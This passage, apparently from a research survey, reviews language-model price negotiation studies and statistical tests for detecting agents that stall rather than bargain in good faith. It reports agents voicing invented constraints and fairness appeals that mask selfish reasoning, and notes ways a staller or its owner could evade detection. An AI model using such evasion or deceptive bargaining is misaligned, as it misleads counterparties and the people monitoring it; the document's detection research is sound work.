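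Some of the delay came from hard bargaining for a better price. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 in 2.46 rounds when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680 in 2.03 rounds. Liang and Xu read this as the stronger seller profiting by holding out, but the comparison changes the buyer as well as the seller. When GPT-5-mini was the buyer, the GPT-5.2 seller earned $154 more than the GPT-5-mini seller in almost the same number of rounds (2.46 and 2.43). When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, the GPT-5.2 seller earned $247 more and took 0.65 rounds longer. Holding out probably explains only part of GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller.

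Google's Gemini-3-Pro selling to Qwen3-Max was the slowest pairing, averaging 4.70 rounds, almost four times the equilibrium average. All 240 of those negotiations ended in a contract, as did the other 1,200 between the strongest models of different companies.

Patience also went with agreement in a larger tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). Models that opened ambitiously, made measured concessions and were patient got the largest share of the gains and had the highest deal rate. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Five models are too few to prove that patience caused the better results, but a habit of stalling should have lowered the deal rate.

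The transcripts also contain some of the excuses that researchers associate with false negotiators. Liang and Xu had another language model compare what the agents wrote to each other with their private reasoning, over 13,023 turns. That model labeled 9.4% of turns as containing invented constraints, and 56.5% as containing appeals to fairness that hid purely selfish reasoning. Yet nearly all the negotiations ended in a contract. No human annotators validated these labels, so they are exploratory, but they suggest that a language model's excuses are poor evidence of bad faith.

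### Raising the price of delay

The number of rounds alone therefore cannot identify a staller. A better indicator is how that number changes with the cost of waiting. Suppose the buyer has an offer that would earn it $500. If its discount factor is 0.9, it should refuse only if it expects at least $556 in the next round. If the factor is 0.4, it would need to expect at least $1,250, which is more than the entire profit on a low-demand contract. So a buyer that wants a contract should refuse less often when its discount factor is low.

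Now suppose the buyer's owner earns $1,000 from another source if the talks are still open after ten rounds. The discount applies to a contract that the buyer doesn't intend to sign, so it doesn't reduce the $1,000 and gives the buyer no reason to hurry.

The next table shows how the models behaved. The last row comes from a separate set of 540 negotiations, for which Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting, patience and time pressure from the prompts but kept the ten-round limit.

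| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Mean rounds | Agreement | Buyer's share of profit | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 98.0% | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 99.4% | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 99.3% | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 98.9% | 70.9% | 91.4% |
| None | None | 4.02 | 98% | 54.1% | Undefined |

As the buyer's factor fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the talks became 22% shorter and still ended in contracts, as one would expect of agents trying to reach a deal. In the equilibrium, however, only the terms change, and the timing stays at 1.25 rounds. The models adjusted their speed more than the theory predicts and their terms much less.

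The models also responded weakly to the cost of delay. When the buyer's cost of waiting a round rose from 10% of the contract's value to 60%, they still took twice as long as they would have in equilibrium. An observer who expected them to react fully rationally would have suspected all of them of stalling.

Without any discounting, the average rose to 4.02 rounds, and the share of negotiations that ended in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. The quality of the contracts hardly changed. Even without a penalty for delay, the agents typically settled in fewer than five rounds, whereas a staller would have used all ten.

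Liang and Xu describe the discount factor as a cue that affects the pace of the talks. The models may have reacted to the mention of patience and time pressure without calculating how much another round would reduce their payoff, much as GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when prompted to hurry. The comparison between factors of 0.9 and 0.4 is better controlled because only the number in the prompt changes. But both agents saw that number, so the seller could have caused some of the difference by changing its offers to an impatient buyer.

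An agent's failure to respond to a change in the cost of delay is much weaker evidence than a response. When Liang and Xu removed the discounting, Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 2.77 rounds to 4.62, but GPT-4o-mini only went from 3.36 to 3.50 and Qwen3-Max from 3.70 to 3.82. The last two were not stalling, since they had the same payoffs as the others. A Boulware program with a fixed exponent would not react at all. An agent may ignore the cost of delay because it is stalling, because it follows a fixed schedule or because it is bad at arithmetic.

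A staller would find the opposite result hard to fake, because to appear responsive it would have to sign contracts sooner and lose what it gains by not signing. The observer has to count signed contracts and not just short negotiations, since a staller could shorten the talks by breaking them off.

The paper's comparison of prompts with and without discounting implies that the number of rounds has a standard deviation of about 1.6. With that much variation, an observer would need nearly 70 negotiations at each discount factor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.76 rounds, like that between factors of 0.9 and 0.4. With fewer negotiations, a sincere agent could easily appear unresponsive to the discount factor. Only an equivalence test could support the claim that an agent doesn't respond to it.

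### The patience in the prompt and the owner's patience

An agent's owner can write any discount factor into the prompt, so the factor need not match what delay costs the owner. Liang and Xu call the prompted factor strategic patience and the owner's cost of delay economic patience. The two are hard to separate when people bargain for themselves. But a language model can complete a round in seconds, while the owner's costs depend on how long the whole purchase takes, including human review and approval.

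To see whether the choice matters, Liang and Xu gave one side a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then calculated what the first side's owner would have earned given its real cost of delay. When the owner's real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine earned more if the prompt gave a lower figure. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned its owner $234 more when the prompt understated its owner's patience as 0.7.

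When the owner's real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. But they show why an owner in a hurry might deploy an agent that bargains as if it had plenty of time. This owner wants a better price and loses money with every delay, so the agent is bargaining hard rather than stalling.

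Owners can also misstate their patience by accident. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made choices between lotteries and wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent. An agent given only the prompt predicted 71% of their later choices, compared with 74% for one given their earlier choices. The job-offer experiments in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) suggest that an agent may also miss a cost that builds up in real time.

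Because an agent's prompt may not reflect its owner's intentions, an owner can also hide stalling. The owner could give the agent an honest prompt, let it agree on a contract in three rounds, and then leave the contract waiting for approval for a month. The agent's log would show no sign of stalling. To detect the delay, an observer would have to record the time from the first offer to the final signature. Some buyers on Mercari similarly agreed on a price and then delayed paying.

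In an ordinary negotiation, the other side cannot edit the agent's prompt and usually doesn't know what it contains. Liang and Xu leave open whether their results hold when discount factors are private. A counterpart can still make delay expensive through its own offers. The laptop buyer, for example, could offer $800 and announce that the price will fall by $20 every round. A seller that wants a sale and believes the announcement then has a reason to accept early, whatever discount factor its owner wrote into the prompt. A seller waiting for a product launch has no such reason. The announcement is risky for the buyer, because a sincere Boulware seller with a fixed schedule would ignore it and might still be asking for $900 when the buyer's offer drops below the dealer's $600.

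## Measuring rigidity and urgency in language-model price negotiations

An observer often has only a finished log of offers and cannot change how much the agent loses by delaying. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues reduce such a log to two numbers, one meant to measure how abruptly a negotiator concedes and the other how rigid it is. The second number does not measure what its name suggests, which makes it less useful as an indicator of stalling.

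### A curve for a house sale

In the experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller must not accept less than $225,000 and the buyer must not pay more than $235,000, so both can accept any price between those limits. The human negotiations come from an earlier study. Four small OpenAI models also each negotiated 100 times against copies of themselves. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones negotiate better. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from MBA negotiation scenarios, reports that frontier agents perform at MBA level. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but an observer could apply the method to any negotiation log.

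The power-law formula behind the Boulware agent cannot describe a negotiator that holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the price offered in turn *x*. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, the price stays between *d* − *b* and *d* + *b*. The size of *a* sets how steeply the price changes (for a seller, *a* is negative because the price falls), and *c* helps to set when the change happens. For example, a seller with *d* = $230,000, *b* = $5,000 and |*a*| = 1.5, whose price falls fastest halfway between turns three and four, would ask for about $234,990, $234,890, $233,180, $226,820, $225,110 and $225,010 over six turns.

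"Burstiness" is meant to measure the fastest rate of concession, which for this curve is |*a*| × *b*, or $7,500 per turn. Shah and colleagues rescale both parameters to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations they fitted, then multiply them. A negotiator's score therefore depends on the others in the sample, so one extremely steep curve would lower everyone else's score.

The rigidity index uses the two points where the curve bends most sharply, 0.66/|*a*| turns before and after the middle of the drop. (The condition in the paper would actually give 0.88, but 0.66 is the right figure for the sharpest bends.) Between these points, the agent gives up 58% of the ground it will ever give. This phase lasts 1.32/|*a*| turns, and the index is the share of the talks that lies outside it:

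rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*),

where *T* is the number of turns. The seller in the example has a rigidity of 1 − 1.32/9, or 0.85.

### Rigid sellers that gave everything away

The table shows the results for negotiations in which the two sides exchanged messages as well as prices.

| Negotiator | Median price | Buyer's burstiness | Seller's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Turns |
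|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.58 | 5.0 |

Human and GPT-4o-mini sellers have almost the same rigidity (0.72 and 0.74), but the humans typically sold in the middle of the range, while GPT-4o-mini sold at the lowest price its instructions allowed. The rigidity index measures how briefly a negotiator concedes, regardless of how much, so a seller that gives in completely within one turn scores close to 1.

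The GPT-4.1-mini buyers typically started at $225,000 and bought at that price, the best they could get, so they seem hardly to have moved. Yet their value of 0.008 makes them look like the most flexible negotiators in the table, and Shah and colleagues suggest that they were too compliant.

### Four parameters from five or six turns

Part of the problem is that the talks are short. Shah and colleagues fit a curve with four parameters separately to each side's offers. If both sides make an offer in every turn, each side makes five or six offers, which leaves only one or two to check the fit. If a turn is a single message from either side, each side makes about three offers, and many curves pass through all of them.

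The problem is even worse when an agent repeats one price throughout, because *b* is then zero and the curve fits equally well for any value of *a*. The rigidity index could then be almost any number, which may explain the GPT-4.1-mini buyers' score. The index is therefore useless for the Hardliner and the staller in the laptop example, the two sellers an observer would most like to measure.

Shah and colleagues state that the index lies between 0 and 1, but it turns negative whenever |*a*|*T* is below 1.32. A seller that concedes in equal steps produces a nearly straight line, which the curve can fit only with a very small *a*. If |*a*| is 0.1 and the talks last five turns, the seller's rigidity is −1.64. The paper's appendix gives an alternative version that avoids this by counting only the part of the fast phase that falls within the talks. It also defines that phase more broadly, for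 example as any time when the agent concedes at 10% or more of its top speed. At that threshold, the human sellers' 0.72 would become about 0.23 if the whole phase fell within the talks.

The paper also describes the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer. The seller in the example lowers its price every time, so its rigidity would be 0 by this description but 0.85 by the formula. The description is closer to what someone looking for stalling wants to measure, and they can calculate it from the log without fitting a curve.

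Neither burstiness nor the rigidity index includes *c*, so they don't reflect when the concession came. The example seller would score the same whether it dropped its price in turn two or turn six, although only the later drop would resemble a Boulware agent's. The curve can't show retractions, because it moves in only one direction. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a buyer that proposed a price and then made strictly lower counteroffers, a habit it associates especially with smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

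### Rigidity under pressure

Shah and colleagues also changed the negotiators' circumstances. In some prompts, the seller's house was in high demand and there was no hurry to sell, while in others the seller had to sell during a recession. A buyer in a weak bargaining position had young children, a spouse who wanted to move as soon as possible and no other house in view. The price limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000.

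If rigidity reflected motive, it should have risen when a negotiator was in a strong position and could wait. Only GPT-4.1-nano behaved this way, with a rigidity of 0.71 in a strong position and 0.54 in a weak one. The other models were about equally rigid in both positions or more rigid in the weak one. When the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby, GPT-4.1-nano's pattern reversed, with a rigidity of 0.24 in a strong position and 0.74 in a weak one.

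None of these agents could gain from delay, so a rigidity of about 0.7 can come from a strong position, a weak one, or the omission of details such as fireplaces and floor space from the property description. The experiment can't isolate the effect of urgency, because negotiators with good alternatives always had little time pressure. Price was no better than rigidity as an indicator of a negotiator's circumstances. With the full property description, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was between $233,800 and $235,000 in all six scenarios, including the one with a desperate seller.

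The language of the prompt can also affect how a model negotiates. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), the agreement rates of Alibaba's Qwen model differed by 13.9 percentage points between English and Korean, although the confidence interval extended down to zero. Opening prices did not differ between the two languages, but the offers diverged during the talks. An observer who learned what normal concessions look like from English negotiations could therefore misjudge a sincere agent negotiating in Korean.

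### Counterparts whose motives the evaluator knows

When two language models negotiate, researchers cannot directly observe how urgently either one wants a deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated counterparts in TERMS-Bench, the benchmark mentioned earlier. The evaluator knows the counterpart's price limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, while the model being tested sees only prices and messages. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, the counterpart follows fixed rules with some randomness, so researchers can reproduce every negotiation from a seed.

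Each of the 13 models plays 1,800 negotiations, 600 in each of three regimes. In the overlap regime, at least one price is acceptable to both sides. The urgency-shift regime keeps the same price limits but makes the counterpart more urgent on average. In the no-deal regime, the most the buyer will pay is less than the least the seller will accept, so the right outcome is no agreement. Within each regime, the model faces six families of counterpart equally often.

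| Family | How it sets prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly by its own limit, urgency and stance | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Like Candid | Nothing |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the model's recent concessions | Its stance |
| Strategic | Like Expressive | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with a lot of random noise | Weak hints of its stance |
| Adversarial | Exploits fast concessions; aggressive in 80% of cases | Constant pressure, whatever its stance |

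With each offer after its first, a neutral counterpart concedes a share of the remaining distance to its limit. That share is 12% plus 28% times its urgency, before random noise and its reaction to the model's concessions. An aggressive stance subtracts ten percentage points and a conciliatory one adds ten. An aggressive counterpart with an urgency of 0.6 therefore concedes about 19% at a time, the same as a neutral one with an urgency of 0.24. A model that relied only on concession speed could easily mistake an aggressive counterpart in a hurry for a neutral one with plenty of time.

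### How well the models estimated urgency

During the talks, the models reported what they believed about the counterpart. Zhang and colleagues average three errors:

- The error for the price limit is the distance between the estimate and the true limit, divided by the range of permitted prices.
- The urgency error is the distance between the estimated and true urgency.
- The stance error is a Brier score, half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave and the truth (1 for the correct stance, 0 for the others).

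Suppose a model's estimate of the limit is off by $10 in a $100 range, and it estimates urgency at 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. The counterpart is aggressive, and the model assigns probabilities of 50% to aggressive, 30% to neutral and 20% to conciliatory. The three errors are 0.10, 0.30 and (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)/2 = 0.19, so the belief error is about 0.20.

The next table covers the ten models for which the paper breaks down the belief error. The last column is the share of no-deal negotiations that the model itself ended.

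| Model | Urgency error | Stance error | No-deal talks ended by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.192 | 0.345 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.200 | 0.324 | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.221 | 0.326 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.223 | 0.337 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.243 | 0.325 | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.243 | 0.345 | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.246 | 0.339 | 15% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.256 | 0.364 | 16% |
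| GPT-5.4 | 0.262 | 0.337 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.344 | 0.352 | 8% |

These are poor results. If urgency were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25, about the same as most of these models. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues drew urgency from a different distribution. The comparison for stance is more reliable. An agent that always gave each stance a probability of one third would have an error of 0.333, and seven of the ten models did worse.

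The estimates didn't improve over the ten rounds, either. Every frontier model's overall belief error stayed flat or rose. Later rounds may contain harder cases because easy negotiations end early, but there is no sign that the models learned much from watching a counterpart for longer.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest urgency error but was by far the worst negotiator. To measure the value of better information, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 some of the hidden facts and hid the counterpart's messages. When GPT-5 knew the simulator's rules and the counterpart's family, it captured 61% of the available gains. Adding the counterpart's urgency and stance raised this only to 64%, but adding its price limit raised it to 97%. GPT-4o-mini captured only 18% even with full information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar gap between having information and using it. The models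 it tested often worked out what their partner valued, yet the final price mainly followed the first price proposed.

All 13 models earned slightly less when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when the wording revealed nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages made the models concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. A language model that reads transcripts to detect stalling might overreact to tone in the same way, so an observer should also test it on the prices alone.

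### Staying in hopeless talks

The models almost never made a deal in the no-deal regime, but most of them rarely ended the talks themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 ended them in only 6% of cases, and in nearly all the others the counterpart walked out first. From round five on, the counterpart may leave if the model's offer is beyond its limit. If the offer misses the limit by 10% of the price range, the counterpart has an 18% chance of leaving in round five and a 50% chance in round ten.

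A stalling agent would stay in the negotiation too, but these models had no reason to stall. They also had little reason to leave, because they lost nothing by negotiating for another round, unlike the laptop seller, whose offer from a dealer was losing value.

GPT-4o-mini walked out of every negotiation in which no deal was possible, but also out of almost half of those in which one was. The first figure alone would make its judgement look excellent, so an observer needs both to assess whether an agent recognises hopeless talks.

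### What a stalling detector could learn from TERMS-Bench

These counterparts would be useful for measuring how often a stalling detector wrongly flags sincere agents. The Adversarial family provides the hardest cases. If the tested model has recently conceded more than about 6% of the price range per offer, an aggressive member of this family with an urgency of 0.5 stops conceding, apart from random noise. Its log then looks like a staller's, and its messages are hostile. But it may still accept any offer within its limit, so a detector that flags it has misclassified tough bargaining as stalling. In the no-deal regime, talks fail only because no price suits both sides, so it provides a second check.

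TERMS-Bench cannot be used to measure how often a detector would catch real stallers, because it contains none. Urgency changes how a counterpart behaves but not what it earns. Even a counterpart with an urgency of zero gains nothing by waiting, and a failed negotiation is worth zero to it. In one extension, the tested model loses a fixed amount each round, so delay hurts the model, but the counterpart still earns nothing by delaying.

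Researchers could extend TERMS-Bench with a counterpart whose payoff from no deal rises every round, as the laptop seller's does while waiting for a product launch. They could pair it with a sincere counterpart that makes the same offers, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising a high price. Acceptances in TERMS-Bench are binding, so the protocol would also need a confirmation step like the one in the laptop example.

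A language model prompted to stall might not do so, although prompting one would be easier than programming a new counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues compared freight carriers that followed fixed rules with language models prompted to play the same characters. Rule-based carriers of the "Anchoring" type, which open with extreme demands, reached agreement in 24.4% of cases, while language models playing that type did so in 63.0%. The models apparently didn't always respect the limits at which they were supposed to walk away. Researchers who label transcripts by the instructions in the prompt could therefore mislabel agents that sign contracts as stallers, so they should first check that each agent refuses deals that a sincere one would accept.

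## Statistical tests for stalling

To claim that an agent refuses deals a sincere agent would accept, an observer needs a test with a known false alarm rate. Some tests use only the recorded offers, while others change the agent's circumstances and measure its response. In the laptop example, the Boulware seller starts lowering its price in round 82 of 100, while the Hardliner and the staller ask $900 throughout.

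### A late curve against a flat line

With a single log, an observer can compare two descriptions of the seller's prices. Under the null hypothesis, which the observer keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true, the price is flat. Under the alternative, it follows a Boulware curve,

price = 900 − *A* × *t*^(1/*e*),

where *t* is the share of the rounds that has passed and *A* is the total concession in dollars. A likelihood ratio test measures how much better the curve fits than the flat line. If the prices vary around their schedule with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of σ, the test statistic is the reduction in the sum of squared errors divided by σ².

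The programs in the example make no random errors, so one lower price would rule out a flat line. Real logs are noisier because a seller might adjust its price for shipping, or the observer might have to estimate the utility of a contract with several issues. The calculations here assume that σ is $10.

Statisticians normally compare a likelihood-ratio statistic with a chi-squared distribution, using Wilks's theorem (1938). Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, review the cases in which the theorem fails, and two of them apply here. First, the model covers only concessions, so *A* cannot be negative, and a flat line (*A* = 0) lies on the boundary of its possible values. Second, *e* has no meaning for a flat line, because a seller that never concedes has no concession curve.

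If the observer knows *e*, the boundary is the only remaining problem. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) credits the solution to Chernoff in 1954. For a flat seller, the statistic is zero half the time and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. This is because random errors are as likely to make the prices drift up as down, and when they drift up, the best-fitting concession is zero. The statistic therefore exceeds 2.71 only 5% of the time, so the observer should use that critical value instead of the usual 3.84.

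If the observer doesn't know *e*, the test tries many curves and keeps the best, which gives random errors more chances to look like a concession. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the statistic behaves like the maximum of a random process with one value for each *e*. The paper's theory includes earlier results by Davies, whose approximation puts the critical value at about 4.4 if *e* can lie anywhere between 0.02 and 1. An observer who used 2.71 instead would wrongly detect a concession in about 12% of flat logs.

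Simulation avoids these approximations. The observer generates perhaps 10,000 flat logs with the same length and noise as the real one, fits both models to each, and finds the value that only 5% of the test statistics exceed. The simulated prices have to come from a perfectly flat schedule, not from the fitted curve. The reading list in *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (2019) includes a paper on how the bootstrap, which simulates from the observed data, goes wrong at a boundary. According to *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (2026), other parameters close to their own limits also change the null distribution. For example, if the model allows for differences between sessions and these are close to zero, the simulation has to reproduce those near-zero differences too.

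The next table gives the chance that the test detects a $300 Boulware concession if the observer knows *e* and stops the log early.

| Log ends after round | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 14% | 5% |
| 85 | 59% | 5% |
| 90 | over 99% | 7% |
| 95 | over 99% | 89% |

A figure of 5% means the test detects a concession no more often than it raises a false alarm. At round 90, a flat result is good evidence that the seller isn't using *e* = 0.05, but almost no evidence that it isn't using *e* = 0.02. A detected concession doesn't rule out stalling, because by round 100 the test would almost certainly also detect a drop from $900 to $850, and $850 may still be more than the buyer can pay.

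### Time to the first concession

Survival analysis uses many negotiations to estimate how long a seller holds out before it first concedes. The null hypothesis is that the suspected seller holds out as long as sincere sellers in the same market. The observer needs to know when each first concession came, when and why negotiations without a concession ended, and the same facts for a reference group of sincere sellers.

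If the server crashes in round 40, the observer knows only that the seller held out for at least 40 rounds. This is called censoring. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains that survival methods often assume censoring is non-informative, meaning that when a record stops is unrelated to what would have happened next. A crash probably meets this condition, but a buyer's departure probably doesn't, because buyers have more reason to leave a stubborn seller. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, reports that simulated counterparties walked out on an agent that never conceded in 97% of scenarios. A sale at $900 is a competing event, since the seller can no longer make a first concession after it.

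How an analysis treats abandoned negotiations can change its result considerably. Suppose buyers leave 40 of 100 negotiations before round 50, before the seller has conceded, and the seller concedes in 30 of the other 60. An observer who treats the departures as censoring would estimate that the seller concedes in half of its negotiations, which is correct only if the 40 abandoned ones would have gone like the rest. The true figure could be anywhere from 30%, if the seller would have conceded in none of the 40, to 70%, if it would have conceded in all of them.

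The cumulative incidence function gives 30%, the share of negotiations that actually produced a concession. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* suggests comparing this function between two groups with Gray's test instead of the more common log-rank test. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes a regression version, the Fine–Gray model, which can also adjust for several factors at once, such as the size of the buyer's offers.

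The observer should report both the rate of concession and its cumulative incidence, because the seller with the higher rate can have the lower incidence. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains that the probability of one event also depends on how often the competing event occurs. Suppose seller A concedes at a rate of 2% per round and loses 1% of its buyers per round, while seller B concedes at 3% and loses 6%. Seller B has the higher rate, but within 100 rounds it concedes in only 33% of negotiations, compared with 63% for seller A.

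A staller can defeat the test by lowering its price by only $10. To prevent this, the observer could instead measure how long the seller takes to ask for a price the buyer can afford. A Hardliner at $900 may never ask for such a price, so it would still look like a staller.

### Detecting a change partway through

A sincere seller may start to stall during a negotiation, and a change-point test is used to find when its behaviour changed. For example, a seller might lower its price by $10 every five rounds until round 40, then hold at $820 until the end. The null hypothesis is that one pattern describes the whole log.

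The observer doesn't know when a change occurred, if any did, and so has to test every round. A log of 100 prices can be split in 99 places. If the observer tests each split for a drop in the average price, a crude safeguard against false alarms is to divide the 5% error rate by 99, which raises the critical *z*-value from 1.64 to 3.29. When σ is $10, a drop that begins in the last round then has to be about $33 to be significant, while one that lasts for the final four rounds needs to be only about $17. Late changes are therefore the hardest to detect, although they matter most for negotiating agents. Ekvall and colleagues' theory also treats a change at the very end of a record as a special case, because it has no effect on the data. The critical value should again come from simulation, because the position of the change is undefined when there is no change.

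Detecting the change doesn't show what caused it. The seller that stopped at $820 may have learned of a product launch in round 40, but it may also have reached its lowest price or found another customer. Researchers who study war face the same problem, though they have richer records. *Words of War*, a book on wartime diplomacy, combines computer analysis of archival documents with close reading to trace changes in sincerity during the Korean armistice talks. A price log gives an observer far less to interpret, so they need outside information about what else happened around round 40.

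### Comparing how late the deals come

Sincere agents also settle late, so an observer needs a reference group to judge whether one agent's deals cluster unusually close to the deadline. The null hypothesis is that the agent and the group close the same share of their deals in, say, the last five rounds. If the reference sellers signed 60 of their 100 deals that late and the suspected seller signed 18 of its 20, the *p*-value is about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

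The suspected seller may still be more patient, or have met more patient buyers. The reference group should therefore share the seller's role, payoffs and deadline, and ideally face the same fixed opponents, as in the analysis of the 2011 competition. Private circumstances, such as a buyer's level of demand, also matter. Liang and Xu found that language-model buyers with low demand signalled their type in an average of 64.7% of turns, compared with 21.9% for buyers with high demand. High-demand buyers would therefore be a poor reference group for a low-demand buyer.

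A seller that never signs has no deals to count, so this test would miss the stalling laptop seller. It can only flag an agent that gains from delay but eventually signs, such as a buyer that profits from paying late.

### Why thousands of offers may count as two

A program can send 15,000 offers in a three-minute session, which looks like an enormous sample. But most of those offers follow from a few decisions, such as the program's current target utility. If any two offers in a session have a correlation of ρ, then *n* offers contain about as much information as

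*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 15,000 offers are worth two, and another million would hardly add anything. A Hardliner's offers all follow from one line of code, so they are worth one.

Offers can also vary without any change in the agent's position. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, report that only 25% of the moves in the 2011 competition improved on the previous offer for the opponent. They attribute much of this to agents that chose at random among bids of equal value to themselves. Counting each of the other 75% as a separate refusal would produce thousands of refusals from sincere agents.

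The observer should therefore calculate one number for each negotiation, such as the round of the first acceptable offer, and treat negotiations as the sample. Even the negotiations may not be independent of each other. Liu evaluated 17 models on 1,435 scenarios each, or 24,395 negotiations, but the scenarios came from only 205 underlying situations. The paper's comparisons of bargaining tactics use the 205 situations as the sample, and its confidence intervals come from resampling whole situations.

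A conclusion about a market requires a sample of different agents. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that results varied much more between agents than between types of counterpart. A hundred sellers running the same model with the same prompt are therefore closer to one agent observed a hundred times than to a hundred different agents.

### Changing the deadline, the cost of delay or the fallback

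An observer who controls the conditions of a negotiation can use a coin toss to decide whether to change one of them. The toss is unrelated to the seller's costs or other customers, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the change. To judge whether that difference indicates stalling, the observer still needs to know how a sincere agent should respond.

Baarslag and Hindriks solve this problem for an agent that receives random offers. Suppose each future offer is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the agent, and a failed negotiation is worth zero. With one offer still to come, the agent can expect 0.5 from it and should accept a current offer worth at least that much. With *j* offers to come, the lowest offer it should accept is worth

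*v*ⱼ = ½ + ½(*v*ⱼ₋₁)², starting from *v*₀ = 0.

This gives a threshold of 0.625 with two offers to come, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with 100. For the laptop seller, whose fallback is the dealer's $600, the thresholds with ten and 100 offers to come are about $845 and $892.

The observer can test whether the seller responds to the deadline by having the buyer make random bids between $500 and $900. In some negotiations, the seller learns that ten bids remain, and in others that 100 do. The buyer then bids $870. The null hypothesis is that the number of remaining bids doesn't affect whether the seller accepts. A sincere seller should accept $870 when ten bids remain and refuse it when 100 do, as the Boulware seller would. The staller and the Hardliner would both refuse each time. A language model might also refuse each time because it has lost track of the rounds, so the observer should show it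 the number of remaining bids at every turn.

The correct threshold depends on what the agent can expect from later bids. In a tobacco-control scenario used in the competitions, very good and very bad deals are rarer, and the threshold with ten offers to come is 0.80 instead of 0.86. An agent should therefore accept an offer worth 0.83 in that scenario but refuse it in the simpler case. An observer who used the wrong model of the scenario could mistake a sensible refusal for stalling.

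The same approach predicts how a sincere agent responds to the cost of delay. If each further round costs the agent *C*, its threshold cannot exceed 1 − √(2*C*), however many offers remain. A cost of 0.02, or $8 per round for the laptop seller, caps the threshold at 0.80, or $820. With 100 bids to come, a sincere seller should refuse $870 if waiting is free and accept it if waiting costs $8 a round. The null hypothesis is that the cost has no effect on acceptance.

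Agents differ in how strongly they respond to the discount factor. *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Williams, 2012) describes an agent that predicts its opponent's future offers and uses the discount factor to choose the best time to settle, so it should respond strongly. Language models respond less than theory predicts, and a Boulware program with a fixed exponent doesn't respond at all.

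To test whether a seller responds to its fallback, the observer changes what the seller gets without a deal. In the last round, a sincere seller should accept $740 if the dealer pays $600 and refuse it if the dealer pays $800. The null hypothesis is that the dealer's price does not affect the seller's decision. A staller waiting for a launch would refuse in both cases. Outside a test environment, the observer rarely controls the fallback and may not know what it is. For example, a seller that refuses $740 may have found a customer who will pay $800.

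### Offering a deal the agent demanded earlier

In the earlier-demand test, the buyer offers the seller a deal that the seller asked for earlier. The null hypothesis is that the seller refuses its own past terms no more often than sincere sellers do. The test needs only the log and the seller's answer. If the seller has made several demands, the buyer should offer the one it likes best, since it may have to honour the deal.

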